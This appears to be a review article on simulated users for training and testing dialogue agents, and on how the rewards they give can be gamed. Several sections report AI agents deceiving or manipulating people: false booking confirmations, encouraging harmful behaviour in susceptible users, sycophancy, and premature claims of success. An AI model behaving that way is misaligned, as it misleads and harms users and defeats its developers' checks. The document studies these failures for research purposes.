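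Zhou and colleagues got similar results in a smaller test, in which they asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the User-Sim Index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

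### Can the measures be trusted?

HumanLM-opinion, one of the models trained to imitate people, came last of 31 on the User-Sim Index. On coding conversations in Mehri and colleagues' study, it scored 0.247, practically level with the best of 24. The tasks differed in that τ-bench requires the simulator to follow a detailed instruction about orders and preferences, while the coding study only requires it to pursue a general goal. A simulator's score on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another.

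A more direct way to check a measure is to break a simulator on purpose and see if its score falls. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, did this in November. The team, from UCLA and the evaluation company Arena, worked with real sessions in which users and agents built web apps, games, designs and other things together. A language model turned each session into a profile of the user, and a simulator used the profile to replay the session with a new agent. The team ran every replay with and without a deliberate fault, and tried ten faults:

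- favouring one agent over the others
- staying dissatisfied however good the work is
- approving broken work
- stopping too early
- stating every requirement at the start
- pursuing a different goal
- forgetting requirements
- writing in another person's style
- debugging the work for the agent
- switching language

They tested three earlier evaluation suites. SimulatorArena, from 2025, comes from research on maths tutoring and writing help, and tests how closely simulated users match real people's messages and ratings of assistants. VISTA checks whether a simulated user stays consistent with its profile, knowledge and goal. SWE-Together replays software projects and checks whether the simulated developer raises the same points as the real one. A suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures gave reliably lower scores to the faulty replays. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together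 each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. None detected favouritism.

The combined scores did worse on users who approve broken work. The normal replay beat the faulty one 34% of the time with SimulatorArena's score, 37% with VISTA's and 29% with SWE-Together's, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The faulty user therefore tended to score higher on all three. With SWE-Together's score, this is partly because two of its measures count fewer corrections and less frustration as better.

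Simulated users can be too lenient even when nobody has deliberately introduced a fault. In one replay, the user wanted a YouTube channel with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both image files, and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages "perfect". Training with that user would give an agent no incentive to produce the files.

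Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose measuring simulators at three levels. The first is whether simulated users rank agents as real users do. Each acceptance or satisfied ending counts for an agent, and each correction or rejection counts against it. The second is whether simulated users as a group behave like real users, such as in how often they report bugs and how they respond to errors. The third is whether each replay keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner. Together, these measures detected all ten faults.

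None of the six simulators tested on 351 sessions was best at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator produced the ranking of nine agents closest to that of real users. It put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, with no ties, which gives a Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of 0.67. A simulator that used Claude Sonnet 5 and a profile of each user did better at the other two levels, but got only 26 pairs right.

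The new suite's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the same team designed both the faults and the measures that caught them. Some detections were also weak. When the simulated user had forgotten requirements, the normal replay scored better on the requirements measure in only 60% of pairs. Stopping too early improved the score at the second level, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real users do and cutting it short brought it closer to them. The group-level measures could not distinguish a normal group from one in which half the simulated users approved broken work.

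People did not do much better. Raters asked to pick the faulty replay from a pair were right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the faults may have barely shown in the conversations, but the result also means that having someone read a few transcripts is a weak check on a simulator.

The team also tested the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index. Even when every simulated user in the faulty group stated all requirements at the start, a normal group had only a 61% chance of scoring higher. For faulty users who approved broken work, the chance was 55%. The index counts words and identifiers, so it detects differences in manner more readily than differences in judgement, and an agent in training can exploit either.

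### Who the real people were

The human figures are also limited, because the participants in the τ-bench studies were paid to act out someone else's task and had no money of their own at stake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a real need. A real customer might be angrier, give up sooner, or know the order better than someone who has just read about it. The studies cannot show in which direction these differences shift the results.

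Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations, and kept only those in which it judged that the participant had played the part and answered the survey properly. When checked against one author's judgement, GPT-5 had wrongly rejected 6 of 40 acceptable conversations. If it tended to reject the people who strayed furthest from their instructions, the remaining conversations are more orderly than those with real customers, and the true gap between simulated and real users is larger than the one they measured.

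The users in WildChat and Arena's sessions were pursuing their own goals rather than playing a role. But they were asking a chatbot for help with code, text or a design, which is different from disputing a refund with a shop. None of these studies observed real customers of a business, and companies rarely publish those conversations.

Most of these comparisons also involve ordinary agents, and a simulator that responds realistically to them may not respond realistically to an agent that training has made pushy or evasive. ConvApparel, a set of clothes-shopping conversations from Google, can be used to test this. Some people talked to a good recommender and others to a deliberately bad one, and they reported how satisfied they were. A developer can build a simulator from the conversations with the good recommender and then check whether it reacts to the bad one as people did.

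Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers who can't afford that much human data compare agents broadly in simulation, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people to check that the agents still rank in the same order. When the simulation is used for training, the check has to include both the original agent and the trained one.

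## What do agents learn from users who cooperate too much?

An agent that practises with overly cooperative simulated customers earns reward for habits that depend on the customers' cooperation. Researchers have seen agents develop the habits of asking vague questions and acting without the customer's consent during training. Other such habits are mainly inferred from how rewards work.

### Habits that researchers have observed

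When a simulated user answers any question fully, an agent can earn high rewards by asking vague ones. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask clarifying questions on behalf of a τ-bench agent. The reward measured how much the customer's answer raised the probability that the model assigned to the customer's true goal. In early experiments, a question like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" was enough to get the simulated customer to reveal the next part of its hidden instruction. The model soon settled on repeating such questions, which earned high rewards but did not work in tasks that required asking for a particular detail.

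The team then trained the model with a stricter customer, who replies "No, that's all" to a vague question and gives details only in response to a specific one. In tests with the original cooperative customer, the agent succeeded in 17.8% of tasks when the trained model asked questions and 15.4% when no questions were asked. The model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. The gain is small, but it suggests that training with a strict customer also helps with a cooperative one.

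An agent trained with a customer who always agrees can learn to act without waiting for an answer, because the answer is always yes. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the reward depends only on the final database, then tested what they did when the customer's "yes" didn't reach them. The untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with a cooperative customer, it went ahead 78% of the time. With real customers, some of whom would have said no, this habit leads to unwanted exchanges and refunds.

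Rewarding informative questions would not fix this. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a question that got the customer to give their payment method received a reward of 0.65, but one that only asked the customer to confirm an exchange received −0.05.

### Habits that the rewards predict

A simulated user that recites its hidden instruction supplies names, dates and order numbers in the form the tools accept. The agent can copy them into a tool call, so it gets no practice at working out which order a user means by "the chair from last month".

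When a simulated user accepts wrong claims, the agent isn't penalized for making them unless the scoring program catches them. For example, if the agent tells Mei Davis that her refund will arrive tomorrow, τ-bench does not check the date. The agent also never learns to recover from a correction, because the user doesn't tell it when it has the wrong order.

If users never lose patience, long interrogations cost nothing, as Schatzmann and colleagues' booking strategies showed.

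Some users end the conversation as soon as the agent says it has finished, which could teach the agent to declare success early. An end-state check limits this, because a false claim to have finished scores 0, but partial credit can restore the incentive. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks, one version of the reward adds points for each change that brings the database closer to the target and deducts points for each attempt to break a rule. An agent that has made the easy changes and is likely to break rules on the hard ones scores higher by announcing that it has finished.

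### When asking does not pay

If users state every requirement in their first message, training can produce an agent that never asks questions. Suppose a simulated customer states every requirement up front 90% of the time, and otherwise leaves out details that the agent could recover by asking three questions. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one, and each question subtracts 0.05. Multiplying the reward by 0.95 for every extra turn, a common way to favour quick solutions, has a similar effect to subtracting 0.05 per question.

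An agent that never asks earns 0.90 on average, while one that always asks the three questions earns 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. With *b* = 0.01 in the earlier formula, this difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds of never asking, relative to always asking, by about 148. If one question were enough, always asking would earn more than never asking, because its reward would rise to 0.95.

It would be better still to ask only when something is missing, but that can be hard to tell, since a customer who doesn't mention a colour may not care about it. Let *d* be the share of incomplete requests about which the agent asks its questions, and *f* the share of complete requests about which it asks them unnecessarily. Its average reward is

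0.90 + 0.085*d* − 0.135*f*

Asking therefore helps only if *d* is more than about 1.6 times *f*. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that small agents may not manage this. Agents with 4 billion weights, asked which booking details a customer had yet to provide, listed 62–65% of the missing details but also 53–58% of those they already had. These figures are rough because some of the labels behind them later proved wrong. The third row of the table applies similar rates, *d* = 0.63 and *f* = 0.55, to whole requests. The last column shows the results for real people, if only 30% of them give every detail at once.

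| Strategy | Reward with simulated users | Reward with people |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Always asks three questions | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Asks when something seems to be missing, but is often wrong | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Asks only when something is missing | 0.985 | 0.895 |

Never asking about missing information is the best strategy in training unless the agent becomes good at noticing gaps in requests. An agent that never asks gets 70% of real requests wrong. Training also gives the agent little practice at noticing gaps, because only one in ten simulated requests has any.

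*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on ambiguous references in a dialogue, with a penalty for each question. A model following its natural behaviour asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It scored 0.486, compared with 0.584 for always answering immediately. In one training run with GRPO, the agent stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 attempts. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. The run shows that training can suppress useful questions, but it does not isolate the effect of an overly cooperative user.

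### Customers who digress, complain or ask for the impossible

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer that can be difficult in four ways while still giving the agent all the information it needs. They chose the four behaviours from marketing research and logs of real conversations with chatbots.

To make sure the agent gets all the information it needs, the simulator splits each task into small pieces, and a language model tracks which ones the customer has mentioned. If the customer tries to leave before mentioning them all, another model adds the rest to the message. When the simulator cuts a message short, it treats the lost details as unsent, so the customer mentions them again. Another check stops the customer from leaving too soon. In one example, an agent asked a passenger to confirm a flight booking, and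 the passenger said yes and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book the flight. Training on such conversations would favour agents that book before asking for confirmation.

The table shows success rates with each kind of customer. The MultiWOZ and τ-bench columns are averages over five agents. MultiWOZ is a collection of conversations about booking restaurants, hotels, trains and taxis, which Shim and colleagues turned into 89 tasks with working tools. The last two columns show a small agent's success rates on MultiWOZ after two kinds of training.

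| Customer's behaviour | Example | MultiWOZ | τ-bench | Small agent, cooperative training | Small agent, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | States the request clearly | 61.0% | 29.7% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Requests unavailable services | Wants a window seat, which the tool cannot reserve | 54.1% | 26.7% | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Digresses | Asks for travel tips and complains if ignored | 46.6% | 22.7% | 83.1% | 87.4% |
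| Loses patience | Insults, threatens or hurries the agent after failures and delays | 55.1% | 26.8% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | "Book train, 2" or "I want to res" | 49.5% | 27.8% | 73.0% | 78.4% |

Digressions hurt performance most, because agents that were busy chatting failed more often to make the booking. Agents apologized repeatedly to impatient customers, which used up some of the 30 steps that each agent had. In an earlier trial, GPT-4.1-mini had also transferred 87 of 240 conversations with impatient customers to a human, compared with 17 of 240 with cooperative ones. The team removed the option to transfer for the main experiments.

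The small agent learned by imitating 1,308 successful conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and simulated customers. When all the customers in these conversations were cooperative, the agent did well with similar customers but succeeded with only 61.2% of those who wanted something unavailable. It also invented tool parameters about five times as often with customers who sent incomplete messages as with cooperative ones, as we would expect from an agent trained only with customers who spell everything out. Replacing 60% of the conversations with difficult ones improved its results with every kind of customer, including cooperative ones. Because the agent learned by imitation, this does not show that reinforcement learning with difficult customers would work as well.

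These customers still cooperate by eventually supplying every detail, whether or not the agent asks for it. An agent trained with them by reinforcement learning could therefore do well without asking.

### Users who reveal more as the agent earns it

A *disclosure gate* makes what the user reveals depend on how the agent behaves. Deng and colleagues' strict customer has a simple one, which a specific question opens. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, describe a more elaborate gate for chatbots that offer company and emotional support. It comes from the simulated user in *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of such chatbots. The gate has five ordered states:

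| State | What the chatbot has to do | What the user may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Opening | Nothing | Facts |
| 1. Asked or natural | Ask a relevant open question, or let the topic come up naturally | Facts |
| 2. Felt heard | Describe the user's feeling accurately, without judging it or rushing to advise | Feelings |
| 3. Felt safe | Keep this up for at least two exchanges | Feelings |
| 4. Earned deep trust | Respond well to a feeling the user has shared, without avoiding it or lecturing | Deepest fears |

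The rules classify each chatbot message as one of eight types. Three types can move the user to state 2, 3 or 4, but the user can reach state 3 only after state 2, and state 4 only from state 3. A message that just maintains earlier progress leaves the state unchanged, as does hasty advice. A bland reply returns the user to state 1 from any higher state. Judging or lecturing the user, or raising a known sensitive topic, lowers the state by one and makes the user guarded about the topic.

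One simulated user complains that her parents keep pressing her to meet possible husbands. She would like a partner, but jokes about wanting one until she feels heard. She plays down a painful break-up until she feels safe, and may never admit her fear that nobody will want her, even in state 4. If the chatbot argues that her parents mean well, she goes back to joking.

Liu and colleagues generated practice conversations with a program that applied these rules, then trained a language model on those conversations to play the user. To test such models, they had a chatbot deliberately touch the users' sore points. When an untrained model played the user, 32–37% of conversations still reached the deepest fears, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had only instructions to follow. The rate was 3–8% for simulators that enforced the gate well. Real users of a companion chatbot also tended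 to bring up deep topics after the gate would have opened, but the gate did not predict how much they eventually revealed.

Liu and colleagues use the simulator to evaluate chatbots, not to train them. A chatbot trained with it could exploit its rules. In state 4, a lecture sets the chatbot back one state and a bland reply sets it back three, so a chatbot rewarded for deep disclosures might learn to lecture when it has no better reply.

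### The case for a cooperative start

The main argument for cooperative users is that an agent early in training needs some successes to learn from. An agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same score. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that their scores differ is 1 − *s*⁸ − (1 − *s*)⁸, which is 99% when *s* is 0.5 but only 34% when *s* is 0.05. If the user were so demanding that the agent nearly always failed, the agent would therefore learn nothing from most tasks.

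Bao and colleagues' experiments support training with cooperative users, though not necessarily for this reason. They made communication harder by replacing 20% or 40% of the customer's sentences with a marker for inaudible speech. On τ²-bench, an agent trained with fully audible customers succeeded 53.9% of the time with such customers and 41.2% of the time when 40% of sentences were missing. An agent trained with 40% missing succeeded 47.1% and 39.2% of the time, respectively, so it did no better even under the conditions it had trained in. A lack of successes to learn from can't easily explain this, because the untrained agent already succeeded 32.0% of the time with 40% missing.

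The evidence that the order of training matters is weaker. An agent that could hear its customers at first, then missed more of their sentences as training went on, scored 52.9% and 42.2%. An agent trained on a random mix of these conditions throughout scored 51.0% and 43.1%, which is no real difference. With a smaller model, training collapsed partway on the random mix but ran to the end with the gradual increase, though each was run only once.

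Bao and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithm, GRPO, is part of the problem because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, whether the agent asked for a missing date or repeated a failed search. When they instead assigned credit by comparing turns from attempts that had reached a similar situation, success with 40% of sentences missing rose from 72.0% to 76.8% on ToolWOZ, another set of booking tasks. Their simulated customers were easier than real ones in one way, because the marker showed the agent exactly where something was missing.

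Patience in simulated users seems to be a harmless form of cooperation. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask about details missing from a request for an image. Their simulated users answered only what the assistant asked, and the impatient ones could stop answering at any point. When tested with impatient users, an assistant trained with patient users recovered 69.1% of the missing details, compared with 65.9% for one trained with impatient users. In a test with 76 people, the assistant trained with patient users helped them match a target image more closely than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time.

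The assistant did not choose when to stop asking questions, either in training or in the test with people. When the researchers let the trained assistants choose, in tests with simulated users, the assistants asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details. A developer could therefore start with patient, polite simulated users, as long as those users withhold details until asked and the agent has to decide when it knows enough.

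## Can a simulated user grade its own conversation?

A companion chatbot has no orders to process, so a database check like τ-bench's cannot score it. But the model playing the user already has to predict how the user would react to each message in order to write a reply. A developer can have the model rate that reaction as a number and use the number as the reward. This works for almost any conversation, but it lets the agent earn reward by influencing the grader instead of doing the job.

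### Four sources of reward

The reward can come from the simulated user's stated satisfaction, as in a customer survey, or from a running score of the user's mood. It can also come from a second model that reads the transcript, or from code that checks the result.

| Source of the reward | What it can see | Errors it shares with the player |
|---|---|---|
| Stated satisfaction | The conversation and the user's instruction, but usually not the agent's tool calls | Nearly all, because one model writes both the replies and the rating |
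| Simulated mood | The same, plus any hidden wishes in the user's profile | Nearly all, and a misreading early on carries over into later scores |
| A second model | Whatever the developer includes, such as tool calls or the user's hidden details | Many if it is the same model or a similar one |
| Code | The final data and exact strings in the messages | Only mistakes in the task description |

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight environments that use several of these arrangements. In PersuadeGym, the simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a controversial claim, and the agent argues against it. One call to a language model produces both the user's reply and the user's new stance on a seven-point scale. The reward is the number of steps the user moves towards strong disagreement, divided by six. No part of the system checks the arguments, so the agent gets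 the same reward for swaying the model with an invented statistic as with a real one.

In IntentionGym, the agent asks questions about a vague request, and separate model calls write the user's answer and grade the question. The call that writes the answer is not told which details the request lacks. The grading call has the list of missing details and identifies which of them the question covers. A question scores 1.0 for an important detail, 0.7 for a middling one and 0.4 for a minor one, minus 0.2 for each extra detail in the same question. The score therefore depends on the agent's question, not on the simulated user's answer.

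Using separate model calls to play the user and grade the conversation does not guarantee independent judgement. Suppose the simulated user and the grader each accept 30% of an agent's false claims. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept a false claim 9% of the time. If both calls go to the same model and it accepts the same false claims each time, the figure is 30%. In Simia, one of the systems that Li and colleagues survey, a single model also simulates the tools, so it invents the record of what happened too.

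### RLVER: the user's mood as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a chatbot to comfort people, using a simulated user's mood as the only measure of success. Each conversation has four steps:

1. The simulator receives a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. Someone who asks for advice may really want sympathy, for example.
2. After each message from the chatbot, the simulator writes out how the user would react and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
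3. It then writes the user's next message to fit the new score.
4. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the score reaches zero or after ten turns. The final score divided by 100 is the reward.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 500 scenarios. Its average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In everyday chat, which was not part of the training, its score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1, and remained well below Gemini's 83.3.

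Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable because the simulator derives every change from the persona, the history and the user's goals. This makes a score easier to explain, but a grader can also give reasons for a wrong score. Earlier work found that the score agreed well with an established psychological questionnaire, but used the score only to evaluate chatbots, not to train them.

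DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and the main test, and it also classified the chatbot's replies by strategy. Praise became more common during training, and expressions of deep empathy increased more than eightfold. The team judged each strategy by how much the emotion score rose when the chatbot used it, but those scores also came from DeepSeek-V3. The team checked that the chatbot had not just learned to write more, but this does not rule out flattery, which can be short. Versions that did not write out their reasoning before replying tended to settle on stock reassurance such as "You're not alone". The results show that the chatbot learned to get higher emotion scores from DeepSeek-V3, which may or may not mean that it comforts people better.

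Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding simulated user that accepted 33.1% of the chatbot's strategies, down from 52.4%, and was more reserved about feelings and needs.

| User in training | Chatbot reasons before replying? | Score with receptive user | Score with demanding user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Receptive | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Demanding | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
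| Demanding | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the receptive user worked better even for conversations with the demanding one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict, reserved user gives a weak chatbot too little feedback to learn from, which fits the argument for starting with cooperative users. But because the simulator was also the grader, the demanding user both gave less information and scored more harshly, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

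### Scoring mood and relationship turn by turn

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks negative emotion and the state of the relationship separately, each from 0 to 100, because a customer can calm down and still not trust the company. Its 2,222 scenarios cover comforting someone, holding a boundary under pressure, repairing trust after a mistake and getting to know a stranger. Each scenario specifies a starting point, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. The final score is the average progress on the two scales, from −100 for failure to 100 for success.

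Suppose an angry customer starts with negative emotion at 80 and relationship at 10, and a good outcome would be 30 and 50. A conversation that ends at 50 and 20 has covered 60% of the distance on emotion and 25% on relationship, so it scores the average, 42.5.

During training, each reply also gets its own credit. If *a* is negative emotion and *t* the relationship, and Δ is the change after the reply, the credit is

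½ × (−Δ*a*/100) + ½ × (Δ*t*/100)

The method then subtracts the conversation's average credit from each turn's credit, which shifts credit between turns without changing the total. Training with this addition raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to 22.4, compared with −4.9 when the final score was the only reward.

Qian and colleagues reached a different conclusion in UserRL, where the way they scored the whole conversation mattered more than the way they divided credit between turns. They compared a plain sum of the turn rewards with a discounted sum,

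*R* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

in which *γ* is below 1, so early progress counts for more. With equal credit for every turn, discounting raised the 8-billion-weight agent's average score from 0.508 to 0.565. With discounting in place, three ways of dividing the credit all gave between 0.534 and 0.565. Rewarding each turn only for its own result made training collapse, because most turns earned nothing, including useful questions. The two findings are compatible, since EIBench's simulator updates its scores after every reply and so gives information about almost every turn.

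Rewarding an agent for the user's mood after each turn could teach it to put off bad news. Truthfully telling a customer that their parcel is lost lowers their mood at once, even if the conversation ends well.

EIBench also shows how much a score depends on the model that gives it. Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 models when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max. With each simulator's own model left out, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Both correlated less with a ranking from more than 4,000 human comparisons, at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max as the user and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This suggests that the simulators share some errors, although noise in the human ranking could also produce this pattern.

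Agents learn to exploit such preferences in training. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained with Qwen3-Max as the user gained 25.3 points when tested with the same simulator, but only 13.1 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user. It beat all 15 other models in the Qwen3-Max test, but seven of them beat it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

All 15 models scored below zero when they had to hold a boundary, meaning the simulated user ended up angrier or less trusting than at the start. The scoring formula has no term for whether the model held firm, so a model that gave in could earn a good score unless the simulator marked it down. A database check, by contrast, would catch a refund that the rules forbid.

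### How agents game simulated raters

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown what can go wrong when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on ratings from simulated users. In three of their four settings, another copy of the same model acted as the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Each of several training rounds reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth.

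| Setting | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | To encourage drinking, gambling or theft when the user wanted to hear it |
| Booking | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | To leave out the risks, because users who went ahead had a good time and gave higher ratings |
| Political questions | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

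In one conversation, the simulated user wants three tickets to *Hamilton* for a parents' anniversary, but the booking tool reports that the database connection failed. The simulated user sees only the chat, so it tends to give a false confirmation a good rating and an honest report of the error a poor one. Making the simulated user more realistic would not improve its grading here, because a real customer would also believe the confirmation until the night of the show.

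Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy setting susceptible to manipulation. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while behaving normally with everyone else. The earlier formula, in which training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by exp(reward difference / *b*), suggests why. It applies separately to each kind of user the agent can tell apart, and it doesn't depend on how common that kind is. The agent may learn more slowly when susceptible users are rare, but it is still rewarded for manipulating them.

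The chatbot also learned to target users when the only clue was an arbitrary one, whether their favourite colour was red or blue. In another version, the opening messages gave no clue, so the chatbot had to find out during the conversation which users were susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

These settings were artificial. The booking tool always failed, the team instructed some simulated users to reward bad advice, and no real users took part. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce such strategies, but not how often it would do so in a commercial product.

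*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media, and found that better performance consistently came with more misaligned behaviour. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, counts sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of accuracy) as one form of it.

Models can also learn to game a separate judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to write a person's next message got high scores from a small judge by writing very long replies, repeating affirmations and being excessively polite. Some offered several possible replies in brackets. A reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that wasn't the judge in training.

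### Do simulated ratings match real ones?

On τ-bench, GPT-5.1 rated agents more generously than people did on most questions, but a simulator might do better if it learned from real users. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues tried this in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026). Their simulators write a private evaluation before each reply, with a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the user would criticise, praise or simply carry on.

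Few real users rate individual replies, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training examples. It read WildChat conversations, including what the user typed next, and inferred what the user had thought of the assistant's previous reply. The instructions limited the inferred thoughts to things an ordinary user could notice, such as a missing part or the wrong format. Users criticised the assistant in 14% of these turns and praised it in just over 1%. In the rest, users moved on without doing either, so Gemini had to infer satisfaction from that.

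The best test used 909 conversations about maths and writing that real users had rated. The table shows the rank correlation between the users' ratings and the simulators' average ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Simulator size | Instructions only | Trained on evaluations | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.067 to 0.214 |
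| 12 billion | 0.295 | 0.401 | 0.039 to 0.174 |
| 27 billion | 0.343 | 0.383 | −0.019 to 0.100 |

Training clearly helped the two smaller simulators, but a correlation of about 0.4 leaves much of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Correlation also doesn't measure whether a simulator is too generous, since one that rated every conversation a point too high would have the same correlation. In a separate test on WildChat, the trained 12-billion-parameter simulator criticised the assistant in only 60% of the turns where the real user did. An assistant trained with it would escape criticism for many replies that real users object to.

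The simulator's ratings did work as a reward. Naous and colleagues trained a small assistant and tested it on a set of written tasks. It met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 41.4% after training on the simulator's own ratings and 41.1% after training on ratings from a separate, larger judge. The difference between the last two scores is within the noise, but using the simulator's ratings took less than half the computation. Gemini graded this test too, so the results do not show whether people would prefer either assistant.

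### What makes the reward harder to game

The simplest protection is to have something other than the simulated user grade the conversation. Phan and colleagues do this in MIMESIS, where a fixed simulator only plays the user and a task reward scores the agent. If the grader is a model, it should preferably come from a different family than the simulator. Final testing should also use a different model as the simulator, because EIBench's scores fell when the simulator changed.

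Using a second model as a filter is less reliable. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, which made the problem harder to notice.

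Showing the grader the true state stops an agent from earning a good rating by lying about facts, such as confirming a booking when the call to the booking tool failed. A developer could also hide the outcome from the simulated user during the conversation and reveal it before asking for a rating, as if the customer had already arrived at the theatre without tickets. Neither approach reliably catches an agent that talks a customer out of a sensible trip, because the records then show only that the customer decided not to book.

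A developer can correct a simulator that grades too generously by comparing its ratings with human ratings and adjusting the scale. If the adjustment only raises or lowers scores without changing their order, any conversations the simulator ranked wrongly will stay wrongly ranked. Like other checks on a simulator used for training, the human ratings must also cover conversations with the trained agent. Human raters can miss failures too, as did the participants who judged most of the failed τ-bench conversations to be successful.

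Where code can check part of the result, it can limit what a good impression is worth. One possible reward is

*r* = check × (0.8 + 0.2 × rating)

where the check is 0 or 1 and the rating lies between 0 and 1. A false confirmation earns nothing however pleased the user is, and a correct refusal earns at least 0.8 even if the user is furious. But many versions of GRPO divide differences in reward by their standard deviation within the group. If every attempt passes the check, the rating becomes the only difference between them, and this division can magnify it until it counts as much as success or failure. EIBench's training method sets a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation to limit this effect. Without the minimum, the trained model's score fell from 22.4 to 14.4.

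Code can check whether a refund went to the right card or whether the agent made a forbidden change, but not whether an apology helped, an explanation was clear to the customer or a refusal was kind. Comfort, persuasion, teaching and most advice depend on such qualities, so a person or a model has to judge them. A simulated user's rating of these qualities is a prediction of what people would say, and developers need to keep testing it against real people's ratings as the agent changes.

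## Can training produce more realistic or more demanding simulated users?

The overly cooperative simulated customers in earlier experiments were mostly general assistants told to act as users. A developer can instead train a model for the role on what real people wrote, then either keep it fixed while an agent practises with it or keep changing it as the agent improves.

### Predicting what people write

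Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model called UserLM on 343,951 WildChat conversations to predict the user's messages, rather than the assistant's, as is normally done to train an assistant. A conversation with three user messages becomes four training examples. In the first three, the model learns to produce the user's next message from the conversation so far. In the fourth, it learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

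Each exercise also includes a short summary of what the user wanted, so that a developer can later give the simulator a task. GPT-4o wrote these summaries and left out the details because a simulator with a full description just recites it. But GPT-4o had read the whole conversation, so a summary can mention a wish that the user formed only after seeing the assistant's reply. A simulator that learns from such summaries may pursue that wish whatever the agent says.

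The table compares UserLM-8b, which has 8 billion weights, with two assistants that had instructions to write like a user.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability, according to a detector, that a person wrote the text | 0% | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1 score, out of 100) | 15 | 1 | 64 | – |
| Leaves its own quiz question for the assistant to answer | 80% | 39% | 94% | – |
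| Keeps to its question when the assistant suggests another topic | 89% | 71% | 95% | – |

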